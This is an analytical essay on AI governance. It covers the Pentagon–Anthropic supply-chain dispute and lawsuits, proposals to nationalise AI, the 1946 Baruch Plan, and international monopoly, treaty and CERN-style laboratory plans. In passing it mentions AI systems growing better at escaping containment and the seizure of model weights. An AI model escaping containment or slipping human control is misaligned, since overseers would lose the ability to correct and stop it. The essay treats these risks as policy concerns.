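American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military use had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Dario Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible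 kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem hard to justify together, because Hegseth would be banning Claude as too dangerous in one case and demanding it as essential in the other. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, objected to using the Act this way. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Warren as saying that Congress hadn't passed it to help Trump and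 Hegseth "extort American companies".

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He didn't carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act. The formal designation followed in early March, the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

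A supply-chain designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive information systems. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts disagreed.

The California case concerned a 2010 law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also held that the law covers covert sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling military contractors to avoid Anthropic altogether.

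Lin doubted that officials believed their own explanation. The day after Hegseth's formal designation, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government had initially argued that Anthropic might alter or switch off Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company couldn't access the model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

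Anthropic lost one argument that matters for a future takeover. Relying on *Youngstown*, it argued that Trump had no authority to order all agencies to stop using its products. Lin held that Anthropic hadn't shown that he clearly exceeded his powers, though she blocked agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory. A president seems to have much more freedom to decide what the government buys than to take over what a company owns.

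The second case concerned the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would train in more. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals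 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Pentagon had a real concern, even if it responded badly. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a company may decline the military's business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. However, the majority's reading is too broad, because every frontier developer trains its models and supplies updates, and most train them to refuse some requests. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon could probably threaten any of these developers with exclusion during a disagreement over terms.

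As of November, the appeal was still pending. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other agencies may still use Claude.

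Exclusion is a strong threat but a poor way to build a national project. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Rozenshtein pointed out during the dispute that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed companies' behaviour. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May, Google, xAI and six other technology companies had agreements to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. But a government that excludes a company loses access to its models, while the company keeps training new ones. In April, less than two months after Trump's order, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how they might work together on Anthropic's new Mythos model.

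Harris and Cho write that the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. Such controls can limit who uses a finished model abroad, but they don't give the government control over development.

### Steps towards a national programme

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in November 2024, as the first item on its list of recommendations that year. It asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under Title I. This would centralise funding and give AI priority for materials, but the companies would stay separate rather than form a single government laboratory, and nobody outside the programme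 would have to stop training. The Commission can only recommend, and Congress hasn't created the programme.

In November 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission. The department is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform, and use it to train scientific models and run AI agents that help with research. This centralises public computing and data, which could be useful to a later AGI project, but the companies keep their own chips, model weights and researchers.

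### The argument over nationalisation in 2026

The Pentagon dispute made nationalisation a more practical question. According to Futurism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said during the dispute that he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project. He added that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory. The journalist Casey Newton doubted that Altman wanted the government to take over any time soon. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, warned that an industry will be nationalised if it expects to take everyone's white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military.

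*AI wars*, a July opinion column in the Hindustan Times, says that AI companies will lose enormous sums if their bet on superintelligence fails, and may also lose if it succeeds, because the result may be so powerful that Washington insists on a monopoly. Investors who took the possibility of a government monopoly seriously would have less reason to fund the research, unless they expected compensation.

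In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), Spencer Ackerman opposes bailouts for AI companies. He argues that a few untrustworthy men control a technology that their own employees think might kill everyone. He says the public can't tell whether the companies are building something that could cause human extinction or committing fraud, and he thinks they should lose control in either case. He treats this as a question of sovereignty and names the Defense Production Act as the law the government could use to take control.

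Ackerman's argument for public control doesn't depend on which law the government uses, but the legal route he proposes looks weak. The Act has not included the power to requisition property since 1953, and confiscation without payment would conflict with the Fifth Amendment even if Congress voted for it. He acknowledges that France paid owners large sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. Compensating the owners would make a plan easier to defend in court, but it would be the kind of bailout he opposes.

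Amodei would give the state a veto over dangerous training runs without changing who owns the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he also proposes outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. The rules would apply to every American frontier company, so one that slowed down for safety wouldn't immediately fall behind its domestic rivals. Aschenbrenner wants a merger partly to achieve the same thing. But Amodei's plan would do little about theft or foreign competitors, and officials would need enough expertise to know which training runs to block.

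Ackerman thinks Anthropic's standard for danger is far too lenient. He says a draft bill the company supports would let regulators block a model's release only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objects from the other direction. According to Axios, he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. That worry is reasonable for any licensing scheme, and it applies at least as much to a national project, which would have to recruit from the same few companies and might ban everyone else from competing.

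Outright nationalisation would need Congress, which changes hands in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, data centres, chip sales and the industry's ties to the White House. Some Democrats want a special committee on AI, but some of the incoming chairs are lobbying against one because it would take over part of their committees' work. Under these plans, Congress would oversee private developers rather than replace them. To pass a nationalisation law before Trump leaves office, the Democrats would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

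## A worldwide monopoly: the Baruch Plan and MAGIC

If the United States nationalised all its AI companies, developers in other countries could continue their work. A worldwide monopoly would prevent this by letting one international body do the most dangerous work and forbidding everyone else to do it. Governments seriously discussed this kind of monopoly in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and offered, on certain conditions, to give them up.

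### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to find a policy for the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the board of consultants that did most of the work, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its best-known member. Their proposal, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

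The consultants didn't think inspection alone could work. If countries were free to mine uranium and run large reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each mine and reactor was for, and a country that wanted a bomb could do much of the work legally. So the consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own the world's uranium and thorium, along with the plants that turned them into material for bombs. Anyone else who ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever their reasons. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) argues that an illegal operation is far easier to detect than the misuse of a legal one.

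Countries and private firms could still do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors on leased fuel. The authority would also do its own research, even on explosives, because a new discovery might make some other material dangerous and it needed to know before anyone else did. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

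The scheme had weak points. The leased fuel was supposed to be "denatured", or mixed with another isotope to make it hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists soon criticized this idea, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, write that later experience has not supported it. The consultants also didn't say whether the existing American bombs would go to the United Nations or be destroyed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

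### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and made several changes. He moved mining and refining back to private industry. He also wanted an early survey of uranium deposits, which would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its resources before the United States gave up much.

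Baruch's best-known changes were about punishment. In his speech of 14 June, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to use its veto to escape it. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

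Acheson and others thought Baruch was wrong to make so much of the veto. Only the threat of war could stop a great power set on building bombs, and other countries could make that threat whatever happened in the Security Council. But Baruch had stressed the veto so heavily in public that he had little room to compromise.

Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply on 19 June. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that month, he proposed a treaty that would outlaw atomic weapons, require countries to destroy existing stocks within three months, and give each country six months to pass its own penalties. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, by the end of July he said that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

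Much of the dispute was about which step should come first. The Americans wanted a working system of control before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviets wanted the bombs banned first. Either order left one side exposed. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, compared the American position to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium, before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

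The commission adopted Baruch's principles on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviets disagreed with more than the plan's treatment of the veto over punishments. A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), lists Gromyko's further objections that the commission's report didn't place the control system within the Security Council and didn't put a ban on the weapons first. A New York Herald Tribune report, reprinted in *1946* (Kihss, 1946), understated the disagreement when it called the veto the only major point of divergence, on the grounds that the Soviets had already accepted majority voting for day-to-day inspection. The commission's report went on to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and Gosling writes that the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

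### Why it failed, and what carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin was fully committed to building a Soviet bomb from August 1945. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. The US administration had given up hope by mid-1946 but kept negotiating for propaganda. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe against a larger Soviet army. They also expected to keep their monopoly for many years, but the Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

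Inspections also posed a problem that goodwill would not have solved, because any thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore doubt that clearer policymaking would have saved the plan. They think the plan would have needed very different circumstances, such as military parity between the two countries or a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status.

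They still find it encouraging that, only ten months after Hiroshima, a proposal that would normally have seemed naive was official American policy. But much of its support was shallow, and some supporters backed it only on terms that required the United States to give up very little.

AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that mostly make a monopoly harder. Private companies develop it, the knowledge is widespread, and its economic value is much greater. Additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. AI also has not publicly destroyed a city, as nuclear weapons had by 1946. However, Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another than they had in 1946 and that their interests were less directly opposed, which would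 make a monopoly easier.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a worldwide monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, which the International Atomic Energy Agency has provided since 1957. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. This is true of Stalin, but the United States wouldn't give up anything important until the Soviet Union had been inspected.

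### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a similar monopoly for AI. It would be exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collective (every country could join and share the benefits). They think testing models after training is not enough, because a system might become dangerous during training. They therefore want someone to monitor the training run and be able to stop it.

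They suggest two limits, measured in FLOP. Above the lower one, the "Frontier Threshold", a developer's own government would monitor it closely, audit it and require it to report. Training above the higher one, the "Horizon Threshold", would be illegal by default for everyone but MAGIC. They propose that member states stop training runs larger than 10^24 FLOP.

Cloud companies would do most of the enforcement at first. Almost all AI developers rent computers from these companies, which already track large jobs for billing and to enforce their terms of service. Member states would order them to block any run above the limit, and would check that other members did the same. This works less well for a company like Google, which trains models in its own data centres and would have to police itself. Later, members would keep a directory of advanced chips and deny chips and chipmaking equipment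 to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules.

This is close to the reasoning behind the 1946 proposals, since a very large training run by anyone except MAGIC would be a violation whatever its purpose. But the Atomic Development Authority would have owned the uranium, while MAGIC would leave most of the world's AI chips with their present owners, who could lawfully use them to run existing models. Inspectors would therefore have to tell whether a data centre was running a model or training a new one. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had tried to avoid a system in which inspectors had to detect the misuse of a lawful operation.

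MAGIC's researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, the strongest OpenAI model when the proposal came out, rather than try to build the most powerful AI as fast as possible. They would look for understandable designs with known limits. Once they had a system that matched existing models and was provably safe, they would slowly make it more capable. If they couldn't prove it safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific systems, such as ones for medical research, whose results MAGIC could give to every member at almost no extra cost. General-purpose systems that could do much of the economy's work would come later.

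Hausenloy and colleagues are frank about the problems:

- They have little empirical evidence that safer designs are possible, and expect such designs to be less capable than ordinary models trained with more compute.
- One way to make a model safer is to get the same ability from a smaller network. If that method leaked, anyone could apply it to a large network and get a much stronger model.
- A single laboratory might be slower to solve safety problems than many groups trying different approaches. They would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, at some cost to security.
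- The more countries take part in the research, the harder it is to keep secret. They would let every country join the ban but admit far fewer to the most advanced work.

Scientists at MAGIC would work on computers with no connection to the internet, submit to monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison if they revealed secrets. The proposal cites the Manhattan Project as proof that a large organisation can keep a secret, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project's British team, passed information to the Soviet Union. As an international laboratory, MAGIC would have to vet people from many more countries.

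The proposal leaves out political feasibility. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and a few other countries would pass national bans and then turn them into a treaty. They offer as a precedent the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But industry could switch to a substitute for those chemicals, while companies whose whole plan is to build AGI have no obvious substitute for it.

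### What a compute limit means in practice

The H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres when MAGIC appeared, does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP takes 2.5 billion seconds of work by one chip, or about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand chips could finish in 29 days. The same division gives the times for other runs:

| Size of run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
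|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 500 years | 8 years | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 5,000 years | 79 years | 290 days |

These times assume that the chips work together perfectly, which large clusters don't, and newer chips are faster. But they show how strict the limit is. The reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order was a hundred times higher. Even fairly modest models exceed MAGIC's limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The leading companies don't generally publish the size of their largest runs. If one of them now uses 10^27 FLOP, its run is a thousand times the limit and would take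 a million H100s a month.

Runs of that size are hard to hide, but an operator who already has a big data centre could easily hide a run just above the limit. With 100,000 chips that normally serve customers, the operator could complete an illegal run of 10^24 FLOP overnight. Enforcement therefore requires constant information about what the chips are doing, not just a search for large buildings.

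Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need 10^24 in a little over six years (3^6.3 ≈ 1,000), and a limit of 10^24 would no longer stop anyone from training it. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic research, this would take about three years. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself, which equals nearly two years of average progress.

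MAGIC would keep lowering the limit in response. To hold capability steady at this rate, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in just over four years. Sixteen chips could then do a forbidden run in 18 days, so inspectors would have to watch small companies and university departments as well as giant data centres. *Beyond the Threshold*, which also uses DeepSeek-R1 as its example, argues that adjusting thresholds cannot fix this. That seems right in the long run, although a falling limit could still gain several years.

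### From joint laboratory to ban

Later proposals kept the prohibition but put off or dropped the laboratory. In 2024 ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti went on to lead, published *A Narrow Path*. The plan would first prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep the arrangement stable, and humanity would work towards "transformative AI under human control" only after that. The plan still includes a joint laboratory, called GUARD, and a ban on competitors. A commenter on *A Narrow Path* suggested that the industry might accept this more readily if GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions. That might win over investors, but it would also give the world's only legal developer a commercial reason to hurry.

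In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from superintelligence, published a draft treaty with no joint developer. Two of them, Scher and Barnett, also wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. The United States and China would lead the coalition. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, as the table shows, would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

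Because better algorithms would defeat these limits, Scher and colleagues would also ban research into them. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is the most intrusive part of the treaty, and they say they are "not excited" about it. They include it because, as MAGIC shows, a treaty that limits only the size of training runs lets outside researchers keep making the limit less useful.

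Countries that broke the rules would face diplomacy and sanctions, and then unspecified "other means" of disrupting their work. Scher and colleagues build the treaty around independent checks by the United States and China on each other, because neither would trust anyone else to do it. These checks seem more realistic than Baruch's proposal to abolish the veto and put the great powers under an authority that could punish them, though each side would still have to let the other see a great deal.

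They concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist and that delay would make the treaty less effective. Their draft focuses on training. They write that if someone had already trained a model that could automate much of AI research, the rules would also have to cover the use of existing models, which is more invasive. METR's findings at Anthropic a year later suggest that such a model is much closer than it was then.

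### Should anybody be allowed to build it?

The oldest argument for having a regulator also develop the technology is that it needs to understand what it regulates. Baruch and the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants both wanted the proposed international authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge, so that it would recognise a new danger before anyone could exploit it. Likewise, inspectors who never build advanced AI might miss a new way of training it. A joint laboratory would also give countries something in return for their restraint and give researchers a legal place to work. Somebody also has to learn how to build superintelligence safely if people eventually want its benefits.

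Scher and colleagues object that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, including regulators and international bodies. Putting the laboratory under international control doesn't change that. Exempting one laboratory from the limit also creates a dilemma. If runs above the limit are clearly safe, countries will ask why they can't do them as well, and if they aren't, MAGIC shouldn't do them either. MAGIC's defenders can reply that the same experiment is less dangerous in an isolated laboratory under no pressure to release a product. That is a fair answer for systems somewhat more capable than today's, but it becomes weaker as systems get better at escaping.

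MAGIC's laboratory would also be worth seizing. Baruch feared that a country could take over a nuclear plant and have a bomb in a year. A country that took over MAGIC's laboratory would have the world's most advanced AI at once, if it could copy the weights and had the chips to run them. The Atomic Development Authority would have spread out its plants to reduce this danger, but MAGIC would keep its work in one secure facility, for which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes instead that the central body and every participating state be able to monitor and halt dangerous development. This would make a takeover harder, but any one member might also be able to stop legitimate work.

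A ban without a laboratory avoids these problems, but Scher and colleagues think it might have to last for decades, during which governments would have to resist cheating and forgo any benefits of more advanced AI for medicine or the economy. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a compromise that would allow very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory and prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist. This is sensible in principle, but officials would have to decide which category a model belonged to before anyone had trained it.

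The disagreement is partly about timing. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting their ban once alignment researchers had a record of success over many years, and one condition they suggest is a globally monitored development project. They could therefore end up with something like MAGIC, but only after solving the problem MAGIC is meant to work on. Whether that order is better depends mostly on how much safety research people can do without building more capable systems. If they can do most of it on existing models, there is little reason to take the extra risk of a laboratory now. Otherwise, a ban with no laboratory might never meet its own conditions for ending.

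## CERN for AI: one name for several different plans

CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, belongs to its member states. Twelve European countries founded it by treaty in 1954, when their best physicists were leaving for America and no single country could match the superpowers. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens list the features they think made it succeed. The treaty secures funding for decades, all of it public, so industry has no financial influence over decisions. Each member country sends one scientist and one political delegate to the governing council and has one vote. The treaty also forbids military work and requires CERN to publish its results, but it doesn't stop anyone else from building an accelerator.

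An AGI project could copy the treaty and the public funding, but it could hardly publish everything, since its results would include the weights and training methods that thieves want. People who call for a "CERN for AI" therefore borrow different parts of the model, and they end up with at least three plans:

- A merged civilian project, in which the leading companies and countries pool their chips, staff and secrets to build frontier AI together.
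- A European catch-up effort, in which governments pay for a new developer because Europe has no company at the frontier.
- A safety laboratory, which would study how to make AI reliable and wouldn't need to build the most powerful models.

None of these has to start with a ban on everyone else's training runs, which is what makes MAGIC different.

The basic reason for a safety laboratory, according to Chatham House, is that no single institution coordinates research on safer AI worldwide. This plan is arguably the closest to the original CERN. In Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025), Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out that countries created CERN to advance fundamental science together, not just to pool money for ever-larger facilities. The difficulty is that the strongest models belong to companies, so a laboratory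 that trained none of its own would depend on those companies to give its researchers access.

### Brundage's merged project

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI before leaving in 2024, published a detailed version of the merged project that December. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he proposes a single civilian effort, possibly spread over several sites, that would start with a small coalition and grow until it led the world in AI. He isn't sure it is the right plan, but thinks people dismiss the idea mainly because nobody has worked out the details.

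He calls his sequence the "5-4-5 Plan". Each number is the top of a different scale:

1. Security level 5. The partners protect model weights to the highest level in a framework from RAND, which is meant to withstand the most capable states.
2. Safety level 4. They work out how to keep AI aligned with human values as it becomes far more intelligent than people, and agree on a plan for getting there.
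3. Capability level 5. They build the AI and distribute its benefits. Brundage expects it to outperform any human organisation at any well-specified task on a computer.

He puts security first because anything the partners built together would otherwise be stolen, perhaps by people who would use it recklessly. He puts safety next, ahead of capability, because pooling everyone's chips and ideas would suddenly make AI much more powerful.

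No data centre today is both large and secure. Chipmakers offer features that protect a model while it runs, but these can't hold a full-size frontier model, and no AI company has enough bargaining power to demand better ones. Brundage wants governments to push for them. He also wants chips with tamper-proof location trackers and identifiers, regular tests in which an agency such as America's National Security Agency attacks the defences, and strong protection for whistleblowers. Companies could begin by sharing a site's power supply and guards while keeping separate chips. This stage of the security work would succeed when nobody could remove the weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. The weights would be secret but the project would not, because outsiders would see a secret project as an attempt to race ahead of them.

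In the safety stage, companies would try to break one another's models, which they rarely do now. Outside scientists would study the most advanced models at the secure sites or through specially designed remote access. The partners would merge their separate safety policies into one, and the public would help decide how much risk is acceptable. Brundage asks, for example, whether people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability.

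The partners would wait until then to combine compute, engineers and algorithmic secrets to scale up one system or a few. Brundage considers this the most dangerous step. Afterwards, the project would apply its best AI directly to problems such as disease, offer limited remote access to it, and distribute weaker versions more freely. He leaves open how companies would make money from the results.

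He doesn't ask companies to stop improving their models during the first two stages, so the sequence controls what the partners pool but not how fast AI advances. If progress is now as fast as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest, companies could separately reach the top of the capability scale before anyone reaches the top of the security scale.

### Why anyone would join, and what could go wrong

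If the public came to see the AI industry as reckless, governments might nationalise it or regulate it out of existence. Companies might join a joint project to satisfy governments before that happened. Chipmakers, energy suppliers and builders would gain customers. Some people would take part for the prestige, and others because they thought it was right. If the project's share of the world's AI capacity kept growing, countries would face less danger from one another's military AI and could spend less on their own. Poorer countries would join only if they could count on a share of the benefits.

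Brundage wants the United States to lead, with early roles for its closest intelligence partners and for Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which matter to the chip supply. He thinks the partners can't put off the question of China for long.

The project might start with one company committing 1% of its compute. A second might match it, and the first might then raise its commitment to 3%. Partners could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough others have signed. This seems workable for compute, because a company that lost confidence could take its chips back. It works less well for algorithmic secrets, since rivals can't unlearn them.

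At least one chief executive, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, has sounded interested. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing. He said "I think so", according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), and added that he had always dreamed of developers collaborating scientifically as AGI came close. His answer depends on everyone else agreeing, which is the problem that Brundage's conditional contracts are supposed to solve, but nobody has drawn one up.

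Brundage answers many objections, some more convincingly than others. He admits that the project could become a huge and ineffective bureaucracy, and proposes leaving to companies whatever they do better and planning in advance for winding the project down. He is unsure whether the project should exclude military AI while governments negotiate separate arms control agreements, or develop defensive systems and share them widely.

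He answers the objection that China or someone else might overtake the project by saying that it would have more compute and would absorb ideas from around the world while leaking few of its own. Limiting leaks requires dividing up the project's knowledge so that no single defector could take it all. But he concedes that too much division might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. He also thinks China could be much more competitive in chips within several years.

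A related objection is that better algorithms will eventually let small groups build dangerous AI anyway. Brundage replies that this depends on whether an AI is dangerous because it is more capable than everyone else's or because it passes some fixed level of ability. In the first case, a large lead for the project helps. It helps much less if a group far behind the frontier can still design a biological weapon, and against that threat he would rely on defences that the project's own AI could help build.

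Brundage accepts that his plan resembles the Baruch Plan and might fail the same way, but points out that AI's supply chain is unusually concentrated. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes an essential chipmaking machine that costs about $100 million. This concentration makes controlling the hardware more plausible, but it does less to address the distrust between the great powers, which he also describes as a legitimate reason for scepticism.

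If the partners couldn't make the AI safe in time, they could slow down, but only while their lead over outsiders lasted. They would also need antitrust permission to cooperate, which in the United States might come from an agreement under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

Brundage recognises that the project could concentrate power. He wants to share decisions about how the project's capabilities are used, even though the capabilities themselves would be in one place, as governments do when they regulate an electricity monopoly. Higher-stakes decisions would need approval from more groups, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of them. Voting rules would have to stop a country with a secret AI programme from using its vote to delay the project while its own programme caught up.

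### A European blueprint

The most detailed plan for a European laboratory comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation in Brussels. Its first cost estimate, in *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), was €30–35 billion over three years for a joint institution. The researchers concluded that no single European government or company could afford to compete. They counted about 32,000 AI chips, most of them older models, in the eight supercomputers of EuroHPC, the EU's joint computing body, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year.

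The follow-up report, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), sets out a design for the institution. About €25 billion of the total would go to data centres. The money would come mainly from the EU, member countries and private partners, with some later income from licensing models and renting out spare compute. The institution would need more money after three years because AI chips last only about four years.

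Its budget would be €10–12 billion a year, around a tenth of what OpenAI and its partners announced for Stargate. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the Chinese company DeepSeek did well with relatively few resources, and that new research methods had given latecomers a chance to compete. That hope was reasonable in early 2025, but it is weaker if the leaders' own models now do much of the work of improving the next ones.

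The research would follow the model of ARPA, the American defence agency that created the forerunner of the internet. A programme director would get three months to develop a plan and defend it before experts, then wide freedom to run it for five to seven years. The institution would take on ambitious, risky projects and count itself a success if only a tenth of them worked. At least a quarter of its compute and staff spending would go to fundamental work, such as understanding what happens inside a model, so that quick commercial projects couldn't crowd it out.

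Three boards would oversee the institution:

- The Member Representative Board would have one political representative from each country. It would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions on scaling up or releasing models. Votes would depend partly on how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a supermajority.
- The Mission Alignment Board, made up of independent experts, would audit the institution's strategy and publish part of what it found. It would also plan how oversight should tighten as AI became more dangerous.
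- The Scaling and Deployment Board, also independent, would advise on releasing models and check that staff followed the safety and security rules.

Companies could advise but not govern. The plan still differs from CERN, where every member has an equal vote, scientists sit on the council, and industry doesn't pay. Petropoulos and colleagues chose politicians for the main board because they expect governments to seek influence over AI anyway and would rather they did so openly.

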